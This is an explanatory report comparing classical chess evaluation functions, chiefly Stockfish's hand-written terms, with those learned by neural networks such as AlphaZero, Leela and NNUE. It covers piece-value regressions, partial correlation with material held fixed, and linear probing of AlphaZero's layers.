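# Whether neural chess networks learn the same evaluation function as classical engines

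## How classical engines and neural networks judge a position

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. To choose well, it needs an evaluation function, which takes a position and returns one number for who stands better and by how much. For about seventy years, people wrote this function by hand as a sum of terms, each scoring something chess players already talk about, such as an extra piece, an active rook or an exposed king. This sum is called a classical evaluation. Since AlphaZero, a program that Google's DeepMind laboratory presented in 2017, the strongest engines have moved to neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from games or from another engine's scores. Researchers have since examined the insides of several of these networks to find out whether they learned the classical formula or something else.

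### Search and static evaluation

An engine searches by trying its own moves, then the opponent's replies, then its answers to those, and so on. If it could follow every line to checkmate or a draw, it would need no evaluation function, but the lines multiply too fast. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 as a conservative average for the number of legal moves in a position. At that rate, three moves by each side produce 64 million lines. So the engine stops somewhere, scores the positions it has reached with its evaluation function, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.

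A position's static evaluation is its score before any search, and it can differ greatly from the score after search. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives the example of a well-known bishop sacrifice. The two sides have equal material (the value of their pieces), and White has perhaps a little more space, so a static evaluation gives White a small edge. Search then finds that White can take the pawn on h7 with the bishop, give check with a knight, and either mate or win material against every reply. Neither score is a mistake, since they measure different things, but which one a network learned to predict matters later in this report.

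Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described how to program a computer to play chess, said that no simple and exact evaluating function was known and that probably none ever would be (quoted in Cafiero 2026, *Chess*). He proposed an approximate one based on the pieces, the pawn formation, mobility and similar features. Programmers found it hard to get such judgements from strong players and put them into code. Klein reports that Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder, once asked a strong player what was wrong with a bad positional move, hoping to program a fix, and was told that you just don't play like that.

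### Stockfish's classical evaluation

The simplest evaluation function adds up piece values, with nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, and one for a pawn. Stockfish, a free engine that has dominated computer chess for years, had a much more detailed classical evaluation. The code of Stockfish 12 (2020), which the software project Debian keeps in its archive, prints the evaluation as thirteen terms. Each term has a middlegame value and an endgame value, because a feature can matter more at one stage than at the other. The table groups the four terms for individual pieces and gives sample weights from the 2022 version of Stockfish, which differ slightly from those of 2020.

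| Term | What it scores | Sample values, middlegame / endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The pieces, with an adjustment for the square each one stands on | Pawn 126 / 208, knight 781 / 854, bishop 825 / 915, rook 1276 / 1380, queen 2538 / 2682 |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as having both bishops | Depends on what both sides have |
| Pawns | Pawn structure, such as doubled or isolated pawns | Depends on the structure |
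| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens | How well each piece stands | Knight on an outpost 54 / 34, rook on an open file 49 / 26, trapped rook −55 / −13 |
| Mobility | How many useful squares a piece attacks | Knight with none −62 / −79, knight with eight 37 / 26, rook with fourteen 67 / 175 |
| King safety | Pawn shelter, nearby attackers, possible checks | Rises steeply with the danger |
| Threats | Attacks on enemy pieces | Safe pawn attacking a piece 167 / 99 |
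| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can readily stop | On the second rank 2 / 38, on the seventh 284 / 269 |
| Space | Safe squares in the centre, on one's own side | Middlegame only |
| Winnable | How likely the leading side is to convert its advantage | Adjusts the total |

An outpost is an advanced square that a pawn protects and that no enemy pawn can attack. An open file is a column with no pawns on it.

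These numbers are in the program's internal units. To print a score in pawns, the code divides by 208, the endgame value of a pawn. Scores are usually given in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +200 means an advantage of roughly two extra pawns for White (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026, *PAWN*). Because the code divides by the endgame value, an extra pawn in the middlegame adds only 61 centipawns by itself. Stockfish's material term includes the adjustments for squares as well as a count of the pieces. Removing it therefore removes some information about where the pieces stand, while removing only the piece count difference (how many more of each type one side has) keeps all of that information.

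The classical evaluation is nearly a weighted sum, but parts of it are nonlinear. For king safety, the program adds up danger points for enemy pieces that attack the squares around the king, weak squares there, available checks and other factors, then squares the total and divides by 4096 to get the middlegame penalty. A danger of 1000 gives a penalty of 244 units and a danger of 2000 gives 976, so doubling the danger quadruples the penalty. The "winnable" term depends on the sum of the other terms, and the code also shrinks the endgame score in some endings that are hard to win. For example, it multiplies that score by 18/64 when each side has only a bishop and pawns, the bishops are on opposite colours, and the stronger side has no passed pawn.

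The last step blends the two sums. Let $N$ be the total middlegame value of all pieces except pawns and kings, for both sides together. The weight of the middlegame is

$$p = 128 \times \frac{N - 3915}{15258 - 3915}$$

with $p$ held between 0 and 128. Between the two limits the weight changes linearly as pieces leave the board, as Eelco de Groot explained in TalkChess' *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit ?*, a forum thread. If $M$ is the middlegame sum and $G$ the endgame sum after the corrections, the verdict is

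$$\frac{p \cdot M + (128 - p) \cdot G}{128}$$

### One position, added up

Take an invented position. Each side has a king, two rooks and a knight. White has five pawns and Black four, spread over both wings, none of them passed, and the kings stand on g1 and g8. Black has something in return for the missing pawn: a knight on an outpost, more squares for that knight, and a rook on an open file. Suppose that all the other piece, pawn and king terms cancel. From White's side the sum looks like this:

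| Difference | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| White's extra pawn | +126 | +208 |
| Black's knight on an outpost | −54 | −34 |
| Black's rook on an open file | −49 | −26 |
| Knight mobility, two squares against Black's six | −33 | −47 |
| Sum | −10 | +101 |

Black is slightly better under the middlegame weights, and White is about half a pawn ahead under the endgame weights. The piece values in Stockfish's 2022 code give $N$ = 6666, so $p$ is 31, about a quarter of the full middlegame weight. The blended score is (31 × −10 + 97 × 101) / 128, or 74 units, which is 36 centipawns in White's favor.

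The "winnable" term then subtracts 44 from the endgame sum, reducing it from 101 to 57, because there are few pawns and neither king has advanced. The final score drops to about 20 centipawns before rounding. If both sides had all their other pieces back, equally well placed, the middlegame sum would count in full and the score would be −5. The same features can therefore favour either side, depending on what else is on the board. To match this formula, a network would have to reproduce these shifts in the score as well as the terms.

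### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

A neural network passes a position through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear step. The numbers a layer produces for a given position are called its activations. Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of positions until the output comes close to a target. This process sets no target for the activations in between, and no one labels them with concepts such as "king safety".

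AlphaZero's network has two outputs. The value head gives the expected result of the game, and the policy head gives a probability for each move. Training starts from random weights. The engine plays games against itself, using the network to guide its search. Each position from those games gets two labels, the move probabilities produced by the search and the result of the game, and the network learns to predict both. As the network improves, so does the search, which produces better labels for the next round.

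Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero that volunteers have kept improving. Monroe and colleagues trained Leela networks with the same two heads as AlphaZero, except that the value head gives separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. To save computing time, they used games that an earlier Leela network had already played instead of running self-play.

This training uses no evaluation terms written by people, only the rules of chess, including what counts as winning. Any resemblance between AlphaZero's evaluations and those of Stockfish's formula therefore cannot come from copying. It could simply arise because both functions estimate who is winning, and the side with more pieces usually is. The two functions also use different units. The value head estimates the expected result, so advantages of nine and fifteen pawns both come out as near-certain wins, although they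 are far apart in centipawns.

### NNUE and the end of Stockfish's formula

Stockfish's neural network, NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), came from engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It is small enough to run fast on an ordinary processor, and after a typical move the engine recomputes only part of it. Stockfish's developers added it to the code on 6 August 2020, as they announced in *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. The old evaluation function computes its value from chess concepts that experts wrote and tuned, while NNUE starts from basic inputs, essentially which piece is on which square.

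The first NNUE's training target was far less independent of the classical evaluation than AlphaZero's. The developers trained the network on Stockfish's evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, and at that time Stockfish's search used only the classical evaluation. The network learned to predict from the position alone what the classical formula would return several moves later, so it had to absorb some of what search finds rather than just copy the formula.

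NNUE made the engine stronger at once. In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version with NNUE won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version with the classical evaluation. It scored about 63 per cent of the points, a lead of 93 Elo, the rating scale for chess strength. By January 2024 the developers' wiki, which a forum user copied into Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*, put the classical evaluation about 250 Elo behind, even though the engine with NNUE typically searches only half as many positions per second. Both versions use the same kind of search, so the two functions cannot give the same evaluation everywhere. If they did, the slower one would only make the engine weaker. These results do not show how often the functions differ or by how much. Games between strong engines are decided by small differences, so the two evaluations could still be very highly correlated.

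For almost three years, Stockfish used both a classical formula and a neural network, NNUE. Stockfish 12 used the formula when one side led by more than about two and a half pawns in material and piece placement, and NNUE otherwise. By 2022 the developers had raised that threshold to more than eight pawns, and in July 2023 they deleted the formula. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) lists the clean-up after the removal under 13 July. In their note on the change, Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers called the formula "probably the best of its class". But it made up roughly a quarter of the code and was used only for positions that material had nearly decided, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. Removing it made Stockfish about 2 Elo weaker. The first release without it was Stockfish 16.1.

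Meanwhile, Stockfish's developers had begun training its NNUE networks on Leela's evaluations. In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* announced that Stockfish was now using a network trained on Leela's data. For Stockfish 14, the developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Leela had scored most of them, according to the programmer Connor McMonigle in TalkChess' *NNUE training set generation*. The training data for Stockfish 18 included over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For Stockfish 19 (2026), the developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

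The name NNUE covers networks trained in quite different ways. If the 2020 network agrees with the classical formula, that is partly because it was trained on that formula's evaluations. The 2026 network has only a remote link to the formula, but it was trained on Leela's data, which would partly explain any agreement with Leela. Any comparison therefore has to specify which version of NNUE it used.

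### A transformer trained on Stockfish's scores

The last kind of network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers train it to reproduce Stockfish's scores directly, and it plays without search by comparing the scores it predicts for the available moves. Ruoss and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a network can reach grandmaster strength.

A network trained to predict an engine's scores depends on that engine most directly. If its scores closely match the engine's on ordinary positions, the training worked, but the match is little evidence of whether a network trained without the engine would reach the same judgement. The engine's scores may also not come from a classical evaluation function. Since August 2020, Stockfish's scores have usually come from a search using NNUE, a neural network, and from version 14 on, that network was trained largely on data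 from Leela. Testing the trained network on positions unlike those in its training data is still informative, because a network that has learned general rules should do better there than one that has learned familiar patterns.

### Which engine is stronger

Neither family has consistently stayed ahead. Leela beat Stockfish 106–94 in the final of an event that began in March 2020, before Stockfish adopted NNUE (Doggers, *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*). Stockfish then pulled ahead with its own network. Monroe and colleagues have since given Leela a transformer that adds more than 100 Elo over its older network, and with networks of this design Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's (TCEC) eleventh cup. It also won two of TCEC's Swiss tournaments, in which all engines play a fixed number of rounds, finishing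 a point ahead of Stockfish 17 in the second (Chessdom, *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*).

Stockfish has kept the main TCEC title. It beat Leela in the season 28 final with 57.5 points out of 100 (Chessdom, *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*), and a season later it beat the engine Reckless to win its twelfth title in a row (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). These results compare whole engines with very different searches, so they are much weaker evidence about the evaluation functions than the 2020 test inside Stockfish.

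### Three meanings of "the same function"

In mathematics, two functions are the same if they give the same output for every input. By this definition, the network and the classical formula are the same if they give every position the same score, perhaps after the network's expected results are converted into centipawns. A researcher can test this without examining the network's internals by running both on many positions and correlating the scores. However, both count pieces, which raises the correlation even if the two have nothing else in common.

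In a stricter sense, two evaluation functions are the same only if they use the same terms with the same weights. The network would then take account of mobility, king safety, passed pawns and the rest, and an outpost would make up for the same fraction of a pawn as in the classical engine. Matching scores do not guarantee this, because the terms tend to rise and fall together. A side with more space usually has more mobility, so a function that ignored space and overrated mobility might score most positions much as Stockfish did. A network could also use every one of Stockfish's terms but weigh them quite differently.

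In the strictest sense, two evaluation functions are the same if they compute the score by the same steps. Stockfish gets its king safety score by adding up danger points and squaring the total. A network might reach nearly the same number by recognising thousands of typical attacking patterns. The two methods would give noticeably different scores only in positions that those patterns didn't cover.

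For the second meaning the usual instrument is the linear probe, which the AlphaZero studies applied layer by layer. A researcher records the activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of one layer for many positions, computes a chosen term for the same positions with Stockfish's code, and looks for fixed weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n + b$$

comes as close as possible to the term. If the same weights also predict the term on new positions, then that layer carries the information in a form that a simple sum can read off. Whether the network's own verdict depends on that information is a separate question, and answering it usually means changing the activations and watching what happens to the output.

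## Holding material fixed, and what the pieces are worth

Neural networks and classical engines give material roughly the same value. When researchers work out how many pawns each piece is worth in an engine's evaluation, the results are mostly close to the textbook values. This similarity alone can produce a high correlation between the two kinds of evaluation, so a fair comparison has to hold material fixed.

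### Piece values from AlphaZero's games

To find out which piece values AlphaZero's play implies, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, had it play 10,000 games against itself at about one second per move. For positions from these games they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the side to move had than its opponent. They then fitted one weight for each type of piece, plus a constant, in the formula

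$$g = \tanh(w_0 + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q)$$

Each $d$ is the difference between the two players' counts of one type of piece, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The weights minimize the squared error between $g$ and the final result of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Dividing the weights by the pawn's weight gives 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

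Tomašev and colleagues also trained AlphaZero on versions of chess with slightly different rules. Without castling, the values hardly change: a knight is worth 2.97 pawns, a bishop 3.13, a rook 5.02 and a queen 9.49. If pawns may also step sideways, they become much more useful, and the other pieces lose value relative to them, with a knight worth 1.8 pawns and a queen 5.92. So the familiar values seem to follow from the rules of chess, and any system that learns to win under those rules should end up near them. Agreement between AlphaZero and Stockfish on piece values is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence that they evaluate king safety or pawn structure the same way.

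This regression predicts game results, which depend on AlphaZero's search as well as its network. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against treating the numbers as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are less varied and longer than human games.

### Piece values in AlphaZero's value head

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used the same formula to predict the output of the network's value head instead of the result of the game. They repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in training. They fitted the piece weights on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000, using only positions in which the two sides differed in the number of at least one type of piece. They minimised absolute error because squared error gave weights that were systematically too low.

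The piece values settled close to the conventional ones after about 128,000 of the million training steps, but most of the learning came between roughly 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, saw similar progress when he reviewed 100 games between the versions from steps 16,000 and 32,000, before he had seen the measurements. The earlier version evaluated material crudely and lost games through bad exchanges in complicated positions, while the later one evaluated material soundly.

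### Piece values in Stockfish's two evaluation functions

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared the classical formula with an NNUE network using Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both. They computed both static evaluations for 100,000 positions drawn at random from a Leela dataset, then used linear regression to fit piece values to each evaluation. Both sets of values were close to the textbook ones. Relative to the pawn, the classical formula's piece values were a little higher, most of all for the queen, and NNUE's were a little lower.

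They then fitted the values separately for different phases of the game. In both functions, a pawn's value rises relative to the other pieces as the game goes on, probably because one extra pawn often decides an endgame. This is a slightly better test than comparing a single set of values, because it also shows that the values change in the same direction. However, the developers had trained this generation of NNUE partly on Stockfish's evaluations, so the match may come partly from that training.

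In the classical formula's 2022 weights, a knight is worth 6.2 pawns in the middlegame and 4.1 in the endgame, and a queen is worth 20 and 13. Yet the regression on the formula's output put the knight close to 3 pawns and the queen close to 9. This is probably because an extra pawn usually brings other advantages. It may be a passed pawn or part of a better pawn structure, and a regression that uses only piece counts includes the value of those advantages in the pawn's.

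Piece values are a coarse test because they describe the average effect of having one more pawn or knight in a particular sample of positions. Two functions could give a pawn different weights and still produce the same values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 if their other terms compensated.

### What one piece is worth in one position

Averages also hide how much a piece's value varies. *The Value of Chess Squares* (2023) makes the point that a knight's "3" sums up its usefulness over an entire game. To measure a piece's value in a single position, Tang and colleagues took the piece off the board and recorded how much Stockfish 17's score changed:

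$$v = E(P) - E(P \text{ without the piece})$$

Here $E$ is the score after a search to depth 20, so it is not a static evaluation. They did this about 12 million times on positions from grandmaster games played in 2023, then trained networks to predict the values.

A network given only a piece's type, colour and square predicted the piece's value with an average error of 78 centipawns. That is about half the value of a pawn on this measure, since removing a pawn typically changes the score by about 150 centipawns. Giving the network the whole board reduced the error to 65. In two example positions, Black has a bishop on g7. The network with the whole board values the bishop at 453 centipawns in the first, where White's pawns block its diagonal, and at 950 in the second, where it takes part in an attack. The simpler network gives 539 in both.

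| How the values were found | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Lichess study cited in *The Value of Chess Squares* | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 |
| Results of AlphaZero's games (Tomašev and colleagues) | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| The same, with sideways pawn moves | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Removing pieces, Stockfish 17 (Tang and colleagues) | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

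The last row differs from the others. Knights and bishops have their usual values, but a rook is worth less than four pawns and a queen barely more than five. Tang and colleagues suspect that this comes from the scale of the scores. Since version 15.1, Stockfish's developers have tied its scores to the chances of a win, draw or loss. A side that has lost a knight is already in serious trouble, so material lost beyond that changes its chances less and less. The same flattening affects AlphaZero's value head and complicates the controls described below.

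### How shared material inflates a correlation

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) includes a few lines of code that check whether the side to move has more material, using the textbook piece values. It does in 61.5 per cent of winning positions and 5.5 per cent of losing ones. In a sample with equal numbers of each, this check alone would have a correlation of about 0.59 with winning.

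A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. Suppose two evaluation functions both count material, but one also looks at mobility and the other at pawn structure, and that mobility and pawn structure are uncorrelated with each other and with material. If each function has a correlation of 0.85 with material, their correlation with each other is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The two would look closely related on a graph, even though they share only the material count.

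Partial correlation removes this shared part. First, fit a straight line that predicts the classical verdict from material, and subtract the prediction. What remains is the part of the verdict that material does not explain. Do the same for the network's verdict, then correlate the two remainders. Nobody has to compute the remainders to get the answer, because three ordinary correlations are enough. With $x$ for the classical verdict, $y$ for the network's verdict and $m$ for material,

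$$r_{xy \cdot m} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xm}\, r_{ym}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xm}^2)(1 - r_{ym}^2)}}$$

The numerator is the raw correlation minus the correlation that material alone would have produced. Dividing by the denominator rescales the result, since less variation is left once material is held fixed.

Here are two invented cases. In both, the network and the classical formula have a raw correlation of 0.80.

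| | Material matters a lot | Material matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each verdict with material | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Correlation that material alone would produce | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Raw correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Partial correlation | 0.0775 / 0.2775 = **0.28** | 0.55 / 0.75 = **0.73** |

In the first case the two functions are mostly unrelated once material is held fixed, while in the second they also agree on much besides material. If a paper reported only the 0.80, its readers could not tell which case held.

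The partial correlation in the first case is also sensitive to small errors in measuring the correlation with material. If that correlation were 0.88 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would drop from 0.28 to 0.11, and at 0.82 it would be 0.39. When material dominates both evaluations, a study therefore needs many positions and should report its margin of error.

### Three ways to hold material fixed

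Regressing material out of both evaluations, as above, uses every position and gives a single number. It works better with five separate piece count differences than with one material total, because the regression can then fit piece values to each function separately. With one total, a disagreement about whether a rook is worth 5 or 5.6 would show up as a disagreement about something other than material. The signs also have to match, because AlphaZero's network evaluates the board from the point of view of the side to move, while Stockfish's combined terms subtract Black's score from White's. A researcher who doesn't flip one of them when Black is to move will find almost no correlation.

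Another way to control for material is to use only positions where both sides have the same number of each type of piece. This needs no assumption about how a difference in material affects either evaluation. Equal point totals aren't enough, because a rook is worth five points and so are a bishop and two pawns, but two functions can easily disagree about which is better.

The last way is to measure how much r² rises when another predictor is added to material. In the first invented case, material alone predicts the network's evaluation with an r² of 0.72, and adding the classical evaluation raises this only to 0.74. In the second case, r² rises from 0.25 to 0.65. The gain as a share of what material left unexplained is 8 per cent in the first case and 54 per cent in the second. These shares are the squares of the partial correlations, 0.28 and 0.73, so the two methods give the same result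 in this simple setting.

Its advantage is that it also works for the layers inside a network. To test whether a layer carries information about king safety, a researcher predicts king safety first from the piece counts alone, then from the piece counts and the layer's activations together. The difference between the two scores is what the layer adds. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which is about neural networks in general, calls the first score the floor, the best score anyone could get from the network's full input the ceiling, and the difference between floor and ceiling the headroom. For Stockfish's terms the ceiling is 1, because the code computes them exactly from the position. If piece counts predict a term with an r² of 0.5, and the counts and a layer together reach 0.6, the layer has supplied a fifth of the headroom, so treating the 0.6 as a measure of what the layer adds would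 greatly overstate it.

### Where the controls go wrong

Stockfish's material term also scores where the pieces stand, so removing the whole term takes out some of the agreement a researcher wants to measure. Removing only the piece counts leaves in other knowledge about material, such as the bonus for having both bishops, so two functions that both reward the bishop pair would still agree about it. It makes sense to report both versions, since the difference shows how much the result depends on this choice.

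Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is nine points ahead for a single move. A piece count counts that lead in full, and so does most of a static classical evaluation, which relies on search to finish the exchange. AlphaZero's network takes some account of the coming capture. McGrath and colleagues saw this when they used one of its layers to predict Stockfish 8's score and looked at the very largest errors. The prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score in 12 of these positions, and White could take Black's queen in all 12.

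Such positions make a difference in how the functions handle a pending capture look like a disagreement about the position, and they make the piece count a bad measure of material. *DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2016) avoided many of them in training a network by leaving out every position in which the player's next move was a capture. This filter misses positions where the player overlooks a free piece, or has a piece under attack that the opponent can take on the following move. A short search that plays out all the captures before either function is applied would do better.

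AlphaZero's value head cannot go above 1, however large the advantage. If each extra pawn adds 0.2 inside the tanh function, a lead of five pawns gives a value of 0.76, nine gives 0.95, and fourteen gives 0.99, so the last five pawns add less than 0.05. A straight line cannot fit this curve, so a linear regression meant to remove the effect of material from the network's evaluation leaves the nonlinear part behind.

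If the other function's scores keep rising in a straight line, the leftover bend acts as noise and makes the agreement look weaker. If its scores flatten too, as those of recent Stockfish versions do, both remainders contain the same bend and the agreement looks stronger than it is. One remedy is to reverse the tanh before comparing, but this magnifies tiny differences near the limit. With the same 0.2 per pawn, values of 0.990 and 0.995 become leads of 13 and 15 pawns. Leaving out positions that are already decided is safer, though the result then applies only to closer positions.

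Equal-material samples avoid most of the flattening problem, but their correlations tend to be low because the scores span a narrow range, which has little to do with the functions themselves. Two functions might, for example, count material identically, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 300 centipawns. Each also scores the rest of the position by adding a part they share and a part of its own, each with a standard deviation of 50 centipawns. Their correlation is then 0.97 over all positions but 0.50 when material is equal. The 0.50 correctly measures how far they agree about the rest of the position.

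But equal-material positions may also be quieter than others. Players often give up a pawn or a piece for a strong attack, and these positions all drop out of the sample. Many of those that remain are quiet opening positions. If the shared part of the scores now varies by only 30 centipawns while each function's own part still varies by 50, the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.26, even though neither function has changed. Studies should therefore report the spread of the scores and the typical disagreement in centipawns alongside the correlation.

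Measuring the gain in r² does not avoid this problem. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies of the same question, then tested them on data with a different balance of noise. The gain from the network's layers over the simplest inputs fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the available gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network captured about 95 per cent of the available gain both times, so the drop did not show that it had got worse. In chess, a layer might similarly seem to carry less information about mobility in one set of positions only because mobility varies less there, or because the piece counts already predict more of it.

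### The closest measurements so far

None of the studies described here reports how closely a network's evaluation matches a classical engine's when material is held fixed, and none reports the gain beyond material for each layer. Some of them provide part of this information.

Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a regression to NNUE's scores using the five piece count differences and yes-or-no features, such as whether a side has doubled pawns. They left out Stockfish's material and imbalance terms because these overlap with the other inputs. With piece counts held fixed, NNUE's score was still higher for a side with the bishop pair, control of an open file or connected rooks, and for a side whose opponent had doubled pawns. Stockfish's classical formula also rewards the bishop pair and rooks on open files, and penalises doubled pawns. The two functions therefore agree on the direction of these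 effects, but the comparison doesn't test their size. NNUE could give the bishop pair half or twice as much weight as the classical formula does and still agree in direction.

Another of their results allows a rough estimate of how much the two functions agree beyond material. They predicted each function's output from all thirteen classical terms and divided the r² among the terms, averaging what each one added over many combinations of the others. Material received 0.41 for NNUE and 0.57 for the classical formula, far more than any other term. The shares for NNUE add up to 0.75, but the text of the paper puts the total r² below 0.5. If material alone explains 0.41, the other terms explain 57 per cent of the remaining variance by the first figure and less than 15 per cent by the second. Both percentages may be too high, because material shares some of its information with the other terms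 and probably explains more than 0.41 when used alone. The regression could also choose new weights for the terms, so it could match NNUE more easily than the formula as written. The range is too wide to establish how much agreement is left after material.

David and colleagues controlled for material most directly, by building pairs of positions that were identical except for one feature. Their network, DeepChess, takes two positions and picks the better one for White. They trained it only on positions from games that one side won, without the rules or any chess terms. It easily learned the piece values. It also handled pairs that differed in king safety, mobility, passed pawns, isolated pawns and several other features from classical formulas. In many cases it picked a position with one or two fewer pawns because of its attacking chances. They did not report how many pairs they tried or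 how often the network was right, or run a classical evaluation on the same pairs.

DeepChess tested its network inside a classical engine, Falcon, by replacing Falcon's evaluation function, which had more than 100 hand-tuned parameters. The network was four times slower, so the modified engine got four times as much time. It beat the original Falcon 63.5 to 36.5 over 100 games. Both evaluation functions accounted for the value of the pieces, so most of that margin probably came from how they evaluated everything else.

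## AlphaZero: reading Stockfish's terms from each layer

AlphaZero's training included none of Stockfish's terms, so it could have picked them up only by learning to win. McGrath and colleagues (preprint 2021, revised version in PNAS 2022) searched for the terms in every layer and at many points in training. They found that a linear probe can read many of them from the middle layers and can predict Stockfish's total score there with an r² above 0.75, though material could account for much of that figure. Some terms become harder to read again in the later layers.

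### The network, the positions and the terms

The network's input is 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, which cover the current position and the seven before it. Most of the grids mark the squares occupied by one kind of piece, such as the opponent's rooks, with a 1 and every other square with a 0.

Twenty blocks process this input in turn, and each block counts as one layer. A block produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations in all. It combines the numbers for each square with those for the neighbouring squares, so information needs several blocks to travel across the board. It then adds the result to the activations it received:

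$$z^{l} = \max\left(0,\; z^{l-1} + g^{l}(z^{l-1})\right)$$

Here $z^l$ is the activations after layer $l$, and $g^l$ is the block's own computation. Because of the addition, information computed in one layer tends to carry through to later layers unless a block overwrites it. The value and policy heads both take the activations of layer 20 as input.

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase's archive of human games and removed duplicate positions. They sampled 100,000 positions for fitting the probes, 30,000 for tuning them and 30,000 for testing. Since they used the same positions for every version of the network, a change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

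They computed 93 quantities for these positions with the code of Stockfish 8, an old version they chose because others had already written a good deal about how AlphaZero's play differs from it. The quantities come from twelve terms, much like those in the later version described above, and their total. Most terms have separate values for White, for Black and for the difference between them, and for the middlegame, the endgame and the blend of the two. The main results concern the blended differences, the values Stockfish adds up.

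They also added 116 simpler features of their own. Some are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, whether the side to move can capture the queen, or whether the opponent could checkmate if it were their turn. Others are numbers, such as the number of isolated pawns or the material difference using textbook piece values.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

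Each combination of a term, a layer and a saved version of the network gets its own probe. Let $z_n$ be the layer's activations for position $n$, and $c_n$ the value of the term in that position. Fitting the probe means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make this loss as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_i |w_i| + |b|\right)$$

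The first part is the average squared error of the prediction. The second part penalizes the size of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse, so it uses only a small share of the 16,384 activations. Without the penalty, a probe with so many weights could fit chance patterns in the training positions. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each probe, McGrath's team tried 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 and kept the value that worked best on the tuning positions. For yes-or-no features, the weighted sum also passes through an S-shaped function that turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

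The penalty can also hide information. Suppose that a layer contains a term exactly, but spreads it evenly over $k$ activations that are uncorrelated with each other, and that the term and the activations all have a standard deviation of 1. The correct weight for each activation is then $1/\sqrt{k}$. The penalty shrinks each weight by $\lambda/2$, and as long as that leaves something above zero, the probe's score is

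$$r^2 = 1 - k\left(\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, a term spread over 100 activations still scores 0.998, but one spread over 10,000 scores only 0.75, even though the layer contains all of it. Real activations overlap and have different scales, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. McGrath and colleagues give their own example of a set of activations that marks the square of any queen the other side can capture. A sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured, and so miss captures elsewhere.

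The score for a numerical term is r² on the test positions:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ the average value of the term. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0. At 0.75 the squared errors are a quarter of what that would give, so the typical error is half of the term's standard deviation. If Stockfish's total had a standard deviation of 300 centipawns, the probe would typically be off by 150, which is more than a pawn. For yes-or-no features, the test set contains equal numbers of both answers, and the score runs from 0 for half of the answers right to 1 for all of them. Getting 75 per cent right therefore scores 0.5.

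A rising score means that a weighted sum can pick out more of the information in the input. Later layers can only rearrange or lose that information, not create more.

### What the controls rule out

One control fitted the same probes to the raw input. If a term were as easy to read there as in layer 10, the network would have contributed nothing to making it readable. Another control trained the probes to predict random numbers. McGrath and colleagues report a score of zero everywhere, so the probes were not just fitting noise.

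The network at training step 0, which still has random weights, provides another comparison. Even a random network turns the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 new ones, which can make a term easier to predict by chance. For many terms the score was also low at step 0, so their later gains came from training.

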